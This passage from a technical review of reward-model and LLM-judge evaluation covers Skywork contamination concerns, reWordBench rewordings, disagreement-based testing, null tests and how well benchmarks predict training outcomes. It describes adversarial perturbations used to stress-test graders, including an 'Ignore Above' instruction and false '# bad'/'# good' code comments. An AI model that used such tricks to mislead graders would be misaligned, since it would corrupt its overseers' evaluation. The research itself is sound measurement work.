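The comparison could still hide a small effect. Skywork reported one training run for each version, and the 8B model's RM-Bench score fell by 7.1 points after the company removed 6% of the pairs. Retraining can evidently change a score by far more than the half-point changes on RewardBench. Cleaning the preference data also can't remove any benchmark data that was in the base models' own training sets.

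Tuning could still have raised the scores. After releasing the models, the Skywork team filtered its data further, and a 27B model then scored 96.8 on RewardBench. The team did not release that version and said it was unclear whether such high scores came from overfitting or a better training signal.

### The dispute over Skywork-Reward-V2

Skywork released its second series in July 2025. It trained the main models on 26 million preference pairs, selected from 40 million public ones with the help of human annotators and LLM judges. An experimental 8B model, labeled "40M", also used some of the discarded pairs with their labels reversed. That model ranked first on all seven benchmarks in the company's comparison, with 97.8 on RewardBench, 96.0 on RM-Bench and 83.4 on JudgeBench.

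Zhilin Wang (2025) questioned these results in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. Wang had co-written the paper behind Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, one of the reward models that Skywork's model outscored. Wang found it implausible that one model could improve so much on every benchmark when scores on some of them barely correlate. The JudgeBench result was especially surprising, because the benchmark's hard reasoning questions should favor models that can reason at length, and this model scores a response without reasoning first. Skywork had also not released the new preference data, so nobody outside the company could search it as Lambert had searched the first set.

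Wang therefore ran an artifact test on the 154 knowledge items in JudgeBench. After choosing an answer to one of these items, the model must "duplicate that letter five times in a single string", such as KKKKK. The responses also state the answer normally, so the repetition is redundant. Wang deleted the duplication instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses, then scored five Skywork models again.

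| Reward model (all 8B) | Original | Edited | Drop in points | Drop in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1, 40M (experimental) | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 | 21 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 (main) | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 | 7 |
| V2, Qwen3 | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 | 9 |
| First series, v0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 | 9 |
| First series, v0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 | 8 or 9 |

The experimental model started nine items ahead of the main one and ended five behind. It lost 17% of the items it had originally got right, while the other models lost 6% to 10%, so its higher starting score doesn't explain the larger drop.

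The v0.1 model is a useful control because Skywork released it in September 2024, a month before JudgeBench appeared. It was almost certainly not trained on the benchmark, yet its score also fell, by 5.5 points. So the edit probably lowers a model's score by about five points, perhaps because the repeated letters make the final answer easier to spot. About eight points of the experimental model's drop remain unexplained.

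### How certain the difference is

The experimental model lost 14 more items than the main one, or 9.1 points. The uncertainty depends on how many items changed in each direction. If a model got $b$ items right only before the edit and $c$ items right only after it, its net loss is $b-c$, and the standard error of that loss over $n$ items is approximately

$$\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Wang published only the totals, so $b$ and $c$ are unknown. The standard errors are smallest if neither model gained any items, in which case they are 4.3 items for the experimental model and 2.6 for the main one. If the two models' changes are also independent, the 95% interval for the difference in their drops is about 3 to 15 points.

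If each model instead gained ten items, and so lost ten more than its net loss, the interval would run from about −1 to 19 points. Both intervals assume independence and may be too wide, because the models probably lost some of the same items. There is also some measurement noise, since Skywork's own paper gives the main model 76.6% on the same 154 unedited items, three items more than Wang measured. The extra drop is therefore probably real, but 154 items are too few to determine its size.

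### What could explain the drop

Wang proposed three explanations for the high scores, and all three could be partly true. Skywork may have used its experience with the first series to select preference data that helped on the benchmarks. Nearly all the benchmarks had been public since October 2024, so benchmark items may have entered the training data. The base model, Llama 3.1, may also have interacted with the preference data in a way that raised scores on these tests.

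For the last explanation, Wang said that Llama-based models beat those based on the newer Qwen3 by 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, despite training on the same preference data. But in the paper's current table, those gaps are between the Qwen3 model and the experimental Llama model, which was trained on extra data. The Llama model trained on the same data as the Qwen3 model leads by 10.2 points on RM-Bench and 6.6 on JudgeBench.

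The artifact test suggests that the extra data is the cause, because the main and experimental models share a base model and the selected 26 million pairs. The reversed pairs may have taught the experimental model to rely on the repeated letters. Those pairs didn't necessarily come from JudgeBench, since any dataset with the same answer format could have had this effect.

Skywork's filter should have caught any training prompt that copied JudgeBench's sentence asking for the repeated letters, because that sentence is 15 words long and the filter looked for shared 13-word runs. But a reviewer might have cleared the match as a false alarm if the questions were different. The filter also covered only prompts, so it would have missed repeated letters in the responses. Liu and colleagues later searched the full text of each pair, including both responses, for shared runs of 5 to 13 words. An LLM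 judge reviewed the new matches and found no real contamination. This check is stricter but still relies on matching words, so it would miss a paraphrased question.

RewardBench 2 provides some evidence that a leak is not the main cause of the high scores. Malik and colleagues released the benchmark, whose prompts are mostly unseen, only a month before the V2 series. The experimental model leads the main one by 2.4 points on RewardBench 2 and by 1.4 to 3.8 points on the six other tests. If the extra data had helped mainly because it contained material from older benchmarks, the lead on RewardBench 2 should have been clearly smaller than on the other tests.

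### Skywork's evidence from people and from training

Wang also objected that the paper never used the reward models to train a policy. A later version, which appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, includes such a test and a comparison with human judgments.

Skywork measured how often several graders agreed with human preferences in an internal test set kept out of training. Skywork's main 8B model agreed 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is good evidence that the main model learned more than the format of public benchmarks. However, the test labels may reflect the same annotation rules as the training data, which would favor Skywork's models.

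Skywork then used four of its reward models to train policies from two base models. The scores are averages over four policy benchmarks.

| Reward model used in training | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| First series, 8B v0.2 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| First series, 27B v0.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, Qwen3 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B (main) | 40.9 | 52.3 |

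The main model produced the best policy in both cases. Its policies slightly beat the official chat versions of the same base models, which averaged 40.2 and 51.2. The gains over the first series are large enough to suggest a real improvement, but the comparison includes no reward models from other companies.

All four policy benchmarks (MT-Bench, WildBench and two versions of Arena-Hard) use LLM judges to score responses, and LLM judges also labeled much of the V2 training data. If the reward model learned a bias from those judges, such as a preference for longer answers, a policy could score higher by catering to that bias without becoming more useful. Human ratings of the policies' responses would help rule this out.

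Neither test included the experimental model. The criticism and the reply therefore mostly concern different models:

| Evidence | Main 8B model | Experimental 40M model |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in Wang's artifact test | 4.6 points | 13.6 points |
| Agreement with people on held-out preferences | 81.2% | Not tested |
| Average scores of trained policies | 40.9 and 52.3 | Not tested |

The evidence is fairly favorable to the main model, which the Apertus team chose. Its drop was the smallest of the five, and the tests with people and policies support it. The experimental model has higher benchmark scores but no comparable support, so a user choosing between the two has good reason to pick the main one. The evidence doesn't show whether anyone at Skywork knowingly used benchmark data.

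### Why closed training data weaken the check

Wang argues more broadly that the current system rewards builders for keeping their data closed. A fully open release includes the training data, so anyone can search it for benchmark items. An open-weight release includes only the finished model, so outsiders have to rely on indirect methods such as the artifact test. Builders who withhold their data are less likely to be caught if it contains benchmark items, so they have less reason to remove them.

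Skywork published its first dataset, Lambert searched it, and the leaderboard flagged the models trained on it. Skywork kept its second dataset closed, and people debated for a year without being able to establish what it contained. The flag applied only to models known to have trained on the contaminated set, so a builder could have avoided the flag by not disclosing that they had used the same data.

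Wang compares this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Used-car buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they pay an average price, and owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, if users judge reward models only by benchmark scores, builders who are careful and open may lose to those who are neither, and may eventually give up. The prediction is plausible, but Wang gives no evidence that any open builder has left for this reason. Wang also acknowledges that builders can have ordinary business reasons to keep data closed.

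Open data also benefits builders, which may offset some of this. Many other teams adopted Skywork's first dataset, which helped the company's reputation. Openness also let Skywork answer the contamination charge, since anyone could retrain a model on the cleaned data and check that the score held up. A builder with closed data can't as easily prove that it has done nothing wrong.

Wang's quickest remedy is for leaderboards to label every model as open-source, open-weight or closed-source. This would show users which scores outsiders can check, without singling out the builders who disclosed their data. In the longer term, Wang proposes building benchmarks with private data and running a standard test that uses each reward model to train the same policy, though the test would be expensive.

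## Testing a grader on reworded and newly chosen cases

Outsiders can test a grader even when its builder doesn't release the training data. They can reword benchmark items without changing which answer is right, or find new cases where two graders disagree and have a third party decide which is right. They can also give an LLM judge two equivalent answers and check that it prefers neither.

### Rewording the benchmark

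In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) apply 28 changes to items from the original RewardBench. Each change should leave the better response better, so the old labels still apply. The changes are of three kinds:

- Controlled changes follow a template. One puts ten quotation marks on each side of every text. Another, "Ignore Above", pastes the correct response before the prompt and tells the reader to ignore it.
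- Naturalistic changes imitate everyday noise. They include typos, look-alike letters from other alphabets, translation into Spanish and back, and paraphrases by Llama 3 70B.
- Domain-targeted changes apply to code, math or safety items. One adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct code and "# good" to every line of the wrong code. Another uses an artifact in the math pairs, where the correct solution always puts its answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". The change swaps the two formats.

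The team tested seven reward models and three LLM judges from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024, with GPT-4o for comparison. The table shows how many points accuracy fell for seven of the changes. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Change | Average of the ten graders | Range | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 0 | −4 to 2 | 1 |
| Typos (neighboring keys) | 5 | −6 to 17 | 3 |
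| Swapped math formats | 11 | −1 to 23 | 19 |
| Paraphrase | 12 | 8 to 16 | 7 |
| Ignore Above | 17 | 3 to 43 | 2 |
| Look-alike letters | 30 | 20 to 39 | 9 |
| "# bad" and "# good" comments | 59 | 35 to 86 | 30 |

Accuracy fell most under changes designed to mislead. With the false comments, one reward model fell from 96.3% to 10.4%, far below random guessing. The paraphrase result matters more for ordinary use because all ten graders lost at least 8 points when only the wording changed. The reward model with the best original accuracy also lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

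Two of the ten graders may not have been running properly. Skywork's 27B model scored 79.2% on the unchanged items and QRM-Llama3.1-8B scored 70.9%, although both were in the leaderboard's top ten. Wu and colleagues note that they average items differently from the leaderboard, but this doesn't explain why the Skywork model got 90.8% on math and 79.9% on Python when its builder reported 98.1 for the whole Reasoning section. Without these two graders, the average fall on paraphrases is still 12 points.

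Counting changed rankings misses cases where a grader still picks the right response but by a much smaller margin. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, test for this with the Bradley-Terry probability that the right response wins. They calculate this probability for each item before and after a change, $M_i$ and $M_i'$, and divide the average loss by its standard deviation:

$$\hat{e} = \frac{\overline{M - M'}}{\mathrm{std}(M - M')}$$

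To check whether a grader's loss on the changed cases could be due to chance, the test randomly flips the signs of the differences many times and counts how often the average is at least as large as the real one. A grader fails only if the loss is both statistically significant and larger than a margin the user sets in advance. The test is repeated for ten kinds of change, with a correction for the number of tests, since one in twenty would otherwise look significant by luck.

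### Training a grader to score paraphrases alike

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to be less sensitive to wording. Their data was HelpSteer2, a set of conversations with human ratings. For each response $y$ with rating $s$, Llama 3 70B wrote a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, and training minimized

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2\Big]$$

The second term penalizes the model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The team set the penalty's strength, $\alpha$, to 10. The table compares the resulting reward model with one trained on the same data without the penalty.

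| RewardBench section | Original items, standard | Original items, with penalty | Reworded items, standard | Reworded items, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original items in every section but raised it on reworded items in three of the four. Someone choosing between these two models by RewardBench score would therefore pick the one more sensitive to wording.

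The penalty also helped with changes other than paraphrasing. Under Ignore Above, the standard model fell by 57 points and the penalized one by 17. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples helped less. In Chat Hard, the extra examples cut the average fall from 16.6 points to 12.9, while the penalty cut it to 8.7.

The evidence that using the penalized model leads to better outputs is weaker. The team used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, then fine-tuned a policy on the picks. LLM judges preferred the outputs chosen with the penalized model in up to 59% of comparisons. But judges often favor longer answers, so the team repeated the comparison on 100 to 250 pairs in which both answers were nearly the same length.

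| Judge (equal-length pairs) | Best of 64, RewardBench prompts | Best of 64, UltraFeedback prompts | Fine-tuned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 58% | 57% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 54% | 47% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the penalized model still wins overall. However, Qwen's verdicts average about 50%, which is no advantage, and Llama is the less independent judge because it wrote the paraphrases used in training. With samples this small, each figure could easily be off by several points. The training clearly made the grader more consistent, but it may not have improved the policy's answers much.

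### Overfitting or general brittleness

If a grader scores lower on reworded items, it may have overfit to the benchmark's wording, or it may be brittle and do worse whenever any item is reworded. A new benchmark would expose overfitting, but a brittle grader needs better training.

Most of the fall seems to be brittleness, because graders that nobody built to top RewardBench also lost accuracy on paraphrases. GPT-4o lost 7 points, and the standard reward model trained on HelpSteer2 lost about 9 when its results for Chat, Chat Hard and Safety are weighted by size. The leaderboard's top graders lost 12 on average, so overfitting might account for 3 to 5 points. That gap could also have other causes, including the top graders' slightly higher starting accuracy.

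The swapped math formats are a similar case. GPT-4o's score fell 19 points, further than the scores of eight of the ten leaders. Wu and colleagues take the falls as a sign that graders overfit to the answer formats, but boxed answers are common in math training data, so a model could learn to associate them with correct solutions without seeing RewardBench.

Graders can also be brittle outside text benchmarks. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that watch a robot and judge whether it followed an instruction. In one test, rewording the instruction switched the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout between success and failure on more than half of the recordings. Models trained as robot graders changed their verdicts much less often.

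A proper control would apply the same rewording to new, unpublished items built in the same way as the old ones. If $A$ is accuracy before rewording and $A'$ is accuracy after it, the quantity of interest is

$$(A_{\text{public}} - A'_{\text{public}}) - (A_{\text{new}} - A'_{\text{new}})$$

Subtracting a grader's fall in score on new items from its fall on public items cancels out general brittleness, so a clearly positive result would point to overfitting. If the score falls by 12 points on public items and 8 on new ones, about 4 points of the fall are specific to the public items. A grader released before the benchmark is a useful second control, as in Zhilin Wang's JudgeBench artifact test.

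Nobody seems to have run this comparison on RewardBench. The closest work is *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which paraphrased every response in a new benchmark and reports that reward models' preferences persisted. That would be consistent with some overfitting on the older benchmark, but the new one tests a different skill, adherence to a particular user's preferences, and a different model wrote the paraphrases.

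reWordBench's own changes are public too, and builders have begun to report scores on them, as in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). An auditor should therefore add some rewordings of their own.

### Choosing cases on which graders disagree

Reworded items still cover only the topics in the original benchmark. Random new items cover more, but good graders agree on most of them, so telling the graders apart takes many labels. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of labels needed by searching for the cases on which two graders differ most (*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*).

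They took 1,000 prompts from six public benchmarks, had a language model rewrite them to reduce the risk of leaks, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. This gives ten response pairs per prompt, or 10,000 in total. Ten reward models scored every response. Because reward models use different scales, the team converted each model's scores to a range from 0 to 1:

$$s'(q,a) = \frac{s(q,a) - \min}{\max - \min}$$

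The minimum and maximum are that model's lowest and highest scores on the whole dataset. For reward models $A$ and $B$, the discrepancy on a prompt $q$ with responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ is

$$\Big|\big[s'_A(q,a_1) - s'_A(q,a_2)\big] - \big[s'_B(q,a_1) - s'_B(q,a_2)\big]\Big|$$

If $A$ prefers the first response by 0.5 and $B$ prefers the second by 0.3, the discrepancy is 0.8. The team selected the ten cases with the largest discrepancy for each of the 45 pairs of models, 450 in total. Claude Sonnet 4 acted as arbiter and chose the better response in each case. A model won a case if it agreed with the arbiter and its opponent did not, and the team ranked the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the wins.

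| Rank | Reward model | Agreement with the arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.6% |
| 2 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% |
| 3 | Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | 65.3% |
| 4 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 49.9% |
| 5 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 48.3% |
| 6 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1% |
| 7 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 37.6% |
| 8 | Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large-v2 | 36.7% |
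| 9 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 26.0% |
| 10 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% |

The model that came last, which the Apertus team chose, leads Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 table, about eight points ahead of the model that came first. Luo and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks may overestimate how well the last-placed model handles new cases.

The ranking is at least repeatable. It stayed much the same across five runs with different prompts and language models, and five cases per pair gave nearly the same order as 100.

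### What 24.9% agreement means

The ten agreement rates average 49.9%, as they would if nearly every case had one winner and one loser. The last-placed model's rate therefore means that it lost about three-quarters of its most extreme disputes, not that it was wrong on three-quarters of ordinary responses.

If two graders disagree on a share $d$ of all response pairs, and one of them is right in a share $w$ of those disputes, their accuracies differ by $d(2w-1)$. If they disagree on 5% of pairs and one is right in 75% of those, the gap is only 2.5 percentage points. Even that estimate holds only if the selected disputes are typical. Luo and colleagues picked the top 10 of 10,000 response pairs for each match, so their results are weak evidence about the other 99.9%.

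The scaling also affects which cases are selected. Suppose a model's scores normally run from −20 to 30, so that a gap of 10 becomes 0.2 after conversion. A single score of −120 would shrink that gap to 0.07, and the model's opponent would then largely determine the selection. In the three published examples that involve the last-placed model, its gap was two to eight times as large as its opponent's. It had a strong preference in those cases, while the other model had almost none. The team varied the prompts, the arbiter and the number of cases, but not the scaling, so a different conversion might change the models' ranking.

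The arbiter is also a grader, with its own biases. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) found that four families of open models favored answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. As the arbiter, Claude might have a similar bias if the response pool included Claude models. However, three researchers also judged 200 of the cases, and their majority verdict matched Claude's on 94.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4-Plus agreed with Claude about as often, so the result isn't due only to the choice of arbiter.

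Agreement among arbiters doesn't show that the losing model made mistakes, though, because some disputes are matters of taste. In one published example, the question is what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers correctly explain that lemming mass suicide is a myth, and the arbiter chose the longer one. In another, the prompt requests a funny poem for Women's Day, and the arbiter preferred a bold poem to a traditional rhyming one. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that the Skywork model it tested lacked the length bias of three other judges. If the last-placed model also lacks this bias, it could lose many disputes because it doesn't reward length, which may be a good quality in a grader used for training.

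Several of the ten models are also related, so their results are not independent. Five come from Skywork, and the three from its V2 series were trained on much the same preference data. Those three finished seventh, ninth and tenth, which is probably closer to one finding about that data than to three. The top two models share a base model, Gemma 2 27B.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B placed last in the disagreement test, behind the older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, but other tests favor it. *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark, checks whether a reward model prefers the response whose style fits the request. V2 scores 68.0 there and the older model scores 64.7. Skywork's own tests with people and policies also support V2.

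The disagreement test shows that the RewardBench 2 leader has strong preferences that Claude and the three researchers mostly didn't share, and that can't be seen in its benchmark score. This isn't enough to show that the model is a bad grader. A user considering it could run the same search on responses from their own application, then read the disputed cases to see whether they agree with its choices.

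Selected disputes can also serve as training data. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of them, and its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8 to 59.9, but its Focus score fell by 5.4 points.

### Null tests for LLM judges

A null test asks a judge to compare two answers when there is no reason to prefer either. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) is named after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. In its simplest test, the judge sees two identical answers and should call a tie. A reward model that gives identical text identical scores passes automatically, so the test is only informative for judges.

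A judge that always calls a tie would also pass the null test, so Usami and colleagues pair it with a usefulness test on the same prompts, in which the judge has to choose between a right and a wrong answer of similar length. They took 102 items from RewardBench 2, 17 from each domain, and used two sets of instructions. The neutral instructions ask for the better answer, and the strict ones allow a choice only if one answer is materially better.

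| Judge and instructions | Preferences between copies | Correct choices on real pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 59% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120b, neutral | 2 of 102 | 89% |
| gpt-oss-120b, strict | 0 of 102 | 87% |

A grader that makes no errors in $n$ independent trials may still have a nonzero error rate, with a 95% upper limit of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or 2.9% for 102 trials. The team required this limit to be below 5%. The two errors gpt-oss made under neutral instructions raised its limit to 6.0%, so it didn't pass, although its true rate may well be below 5%.

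With strict instructions, Qwen2.5-32B called a tie on 67 of 204 real comparisons, which made it much less useful. A grader can also pass overall but do poorly on one kind of task. On 485 further items, a Qwen3.5 judge with strict instructions never preferred one copy to the other and was right in 80% of real comparisons, but in only 38% of those on precise instruction following.

Exact copies are an easy null test. In a smaller experiment, Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of copied text, but never on 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist. In 58 of those 60 pairs, it picked the same position in both orders, so its preference had almost nothing to do with content. Awuni and colleagues found a similar problem across their panel, where 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the answers were swapped. Random guessing would produce about 50%, so the judges must have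 systematically preferred a position.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), irrelevant labels on the summaries being compared also shifted judges' choices toward one side under two of the three prompting methods tested.

Confirming that two differently worded answers are equally good is hard. Usami and colleagues left 51 pairs of supposedly equivalent RewardBench 2 answers out of their results because no person had checked them. For code, they could check equivalence by running both programs on every allowed input. They built 96 tasks this way, and three judges called a tie on every equivalent pair while nearly always rejecting faulty programs. The programs were simple and came from eight templates, so the judges might do worse on longer code or ordinary prose.

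### How to read the results

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls on reworded items | The grader's choices depend on wording | Whether it overfitted or is brittle everywhere |
| Accuracy holds on reworded items | The grader can handle those particular changes | Whether it learned the items' content from a leak, and how it handles other topics |
| Accuracy falls more on reworded public items than on matched new ones | The grader learned something specific to the public items | Whether this came from a leak, tuning or shared training data |
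| The grader loses most of its disputes | The arbiter dislikes its choices where graders differ most | Its overall accuracy, and whether the disputes involve errors or taste |
| The grader wins most of its disputes | The arbiter shares its preferences in those cases | Whether both have the same bias |
| A judge prefers one of two identical answers | Position or noise affects its verdicts | How often this changes a verdict on different answers |
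| A judge calls a tie on identical answers | It invents no preference in that setting | Whether it can tell good answers from bad ones |

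## Checking whether the benchmark score predicts the grader's usefulness

A grader can do well on reworded and new cases and still be a poor choice for a particular job. The surest check is to try each candidate on the job and compare the results, but a training run can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a post from LMArena, the organization behind Chatbot Arena. Most users therefore rely on a benchmark score to predict the results. How well the score predicts them depends on whether the grader is used to pick finished responses, label pairs for training, or supply rewards during reinforcement learning.

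### Best-of-N

Benchmark scores predict best-of-N results fairly well. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 language model, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of skills such as math, coding and factual knowledge. They used each of 113 graders to pick one response per prompt. The graders' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the average test score of their picks.

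Best-of-N is the use that most resembles the benchmark, since both involve finding the best of several responses to one prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also proves that no grader can beat a perfectly accurate one at best-of-N.

Some of this correlation comes from including very bad graders, as with the correlations between benchmarks. Malik and colleagues published individual results for 17 graders, including three trained on flipped preferences. Across all 17, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result is 0.92. Without those three, it is 0.66. The score is therefore less useful for choosing between two decent graders than the 0.92 correlation suggests.

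The choice of grader may also matter less with a stronger policy. Malik and colleagues first tried generating responses with better models, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that it made little difference which one a grader chose.

### How agreement across prompts can hide poor choices

Developers often check an LLM judge by correlating its scores with human scores over a whole dataset. This can be misleading if they plan to use the judge for best-of-N. Suppose a judge scores two responses to an easy prompt at 0.9 each and two responses to a hard prompt at 0.3 each. Their true quality is 0.95 and 0.85 on the easy prompt, and 0.35 and 0.25 on the hard one. The correlation across all four responses is 0.99, but the judge can't help choose between the two responses to either prompt.

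Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each had four responses from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every response separately from 0 to 100. The main measure was recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of best picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

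GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across the dataset, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Recovery was 21.0%, and GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so the overall correlation mostly reflected GPT-5's ability to tell which prompts had better responses on average.

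Ties were another problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of comparisons between responses to the same prompt were ties. On 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two responses directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. However, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter best-of-4 test that accounted for each method's cost.

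Landesberg repeated the main test with five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Correlation, whole dataset | Correlation, same prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation ranks these five judges in the same order as recovery does. A developer who used it only to choose among them would have chosen well, but might have overestimated how useful the chosen judge would be. Landesberg took the dataset's reference scores as given, so a judge that resembles whatever produced them would look better than it is.

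The problem mainly affects judges that developers validate by pooling results across prompts, as with HealthBench and PLawBench. Pairwise accuracy, the measure in the original RewardBench, always compares responses to the same prompt, but easy comparisons can inflate it too. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each set, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling similar responses apart.

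### Preference tuning

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on fixed pairs of responses, making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers can use a grader to label the pairs before training, but the training itself does not use the grader.

Frick and colleagues used DPO to test whether PPE predicts training results. They took 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each. Nine reward models scored the responses. For each prompt, they paired the response a reward model scored highest, as the chosen response, with one at a random rank, as the rejected response. They trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 blind votes among them and three unmodified Llama models.

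The table shows the results, with RewardBench scores from other papers for the six graders that have them.

| Grader | RewardBench | PPE accuracy, human votes | PPE accuracy, checkable answers | Arena score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 88.3 | 66.6 | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | – | 64.6 | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | – | 62.1 | 60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 59.1 | 64 | 1200 |
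| ArmoRM-8B | 90.4 | 60.6 | 61 | 1189 |
| *None (original Llama)* | | | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 62.4 | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 56.6 | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | – | 61.0 | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 59.3 | 61 | 1172 |

The best grader raised Llama's Arena score by 38 points, enough for it to win about 55% of votes against the original. Four graders produced no improvement, including the one that led RewardBench at the time. Frick and colleagues report a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and Arena scores. The correlation is −0.94 for the six graders in the table that have both scores.

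PPE did better. Its accuracy on human votes correlates at 0.71 with the Arena scores in the table. Frick and colleagues report 0.77 for their evaluations overall, and up to 0.80 when they gave more weight to each grader's weakest types of prompt. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its grader is weak.

Measures of how well a grader ranks whole models had almost no correlation with the training results, because a grader can be right about averages and still choose poorly between two responses, as in Landesberg's tests. For example, of the nine graders, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came closest to the human ranking of 20 language models but agreed with the fewest individual votes.

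With only nine graders, these correlations are very uncertain. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Much of the relationship also depends on the two Athene graders, which some of PPE's creators helped build. Without them, the correlation with accuracy on human votes falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Frick and colleagues also tried dozens of combinations of measure and prompt type, so the winner's curse applies to the highest correlations. With nine graders, the best of 30 independent, useless measures would be expected to reach a correlation of about 0.7 by chance. The inflation here is probably smaller, because the real measures overlap heavily and accuracy was an obvious one to try.

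PPE also had an advantage over RewardBench in this experiment, because its human votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. A control that always picks the longer response agrees with 59.8% of PPE's human votes, a higher rate than three of the nine graders. If Arena users like long answers, a grader that favors them will score well on PPE and produce a policy that wins more Arena votes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that PPE can predict popularity on Chatbot Arena, but weaker evidence that it can predict usefulness elsewhere.

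### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, unlike in DPO, the grader scores new responses throughout training. To test this setting, Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models they had trained themselves to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They then averaged the policy's results on nine tests. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1.

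The table shows seven of the 17. The first five used the same learning rate and number of passes through the training data.

| Grader's base model | Grader's training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
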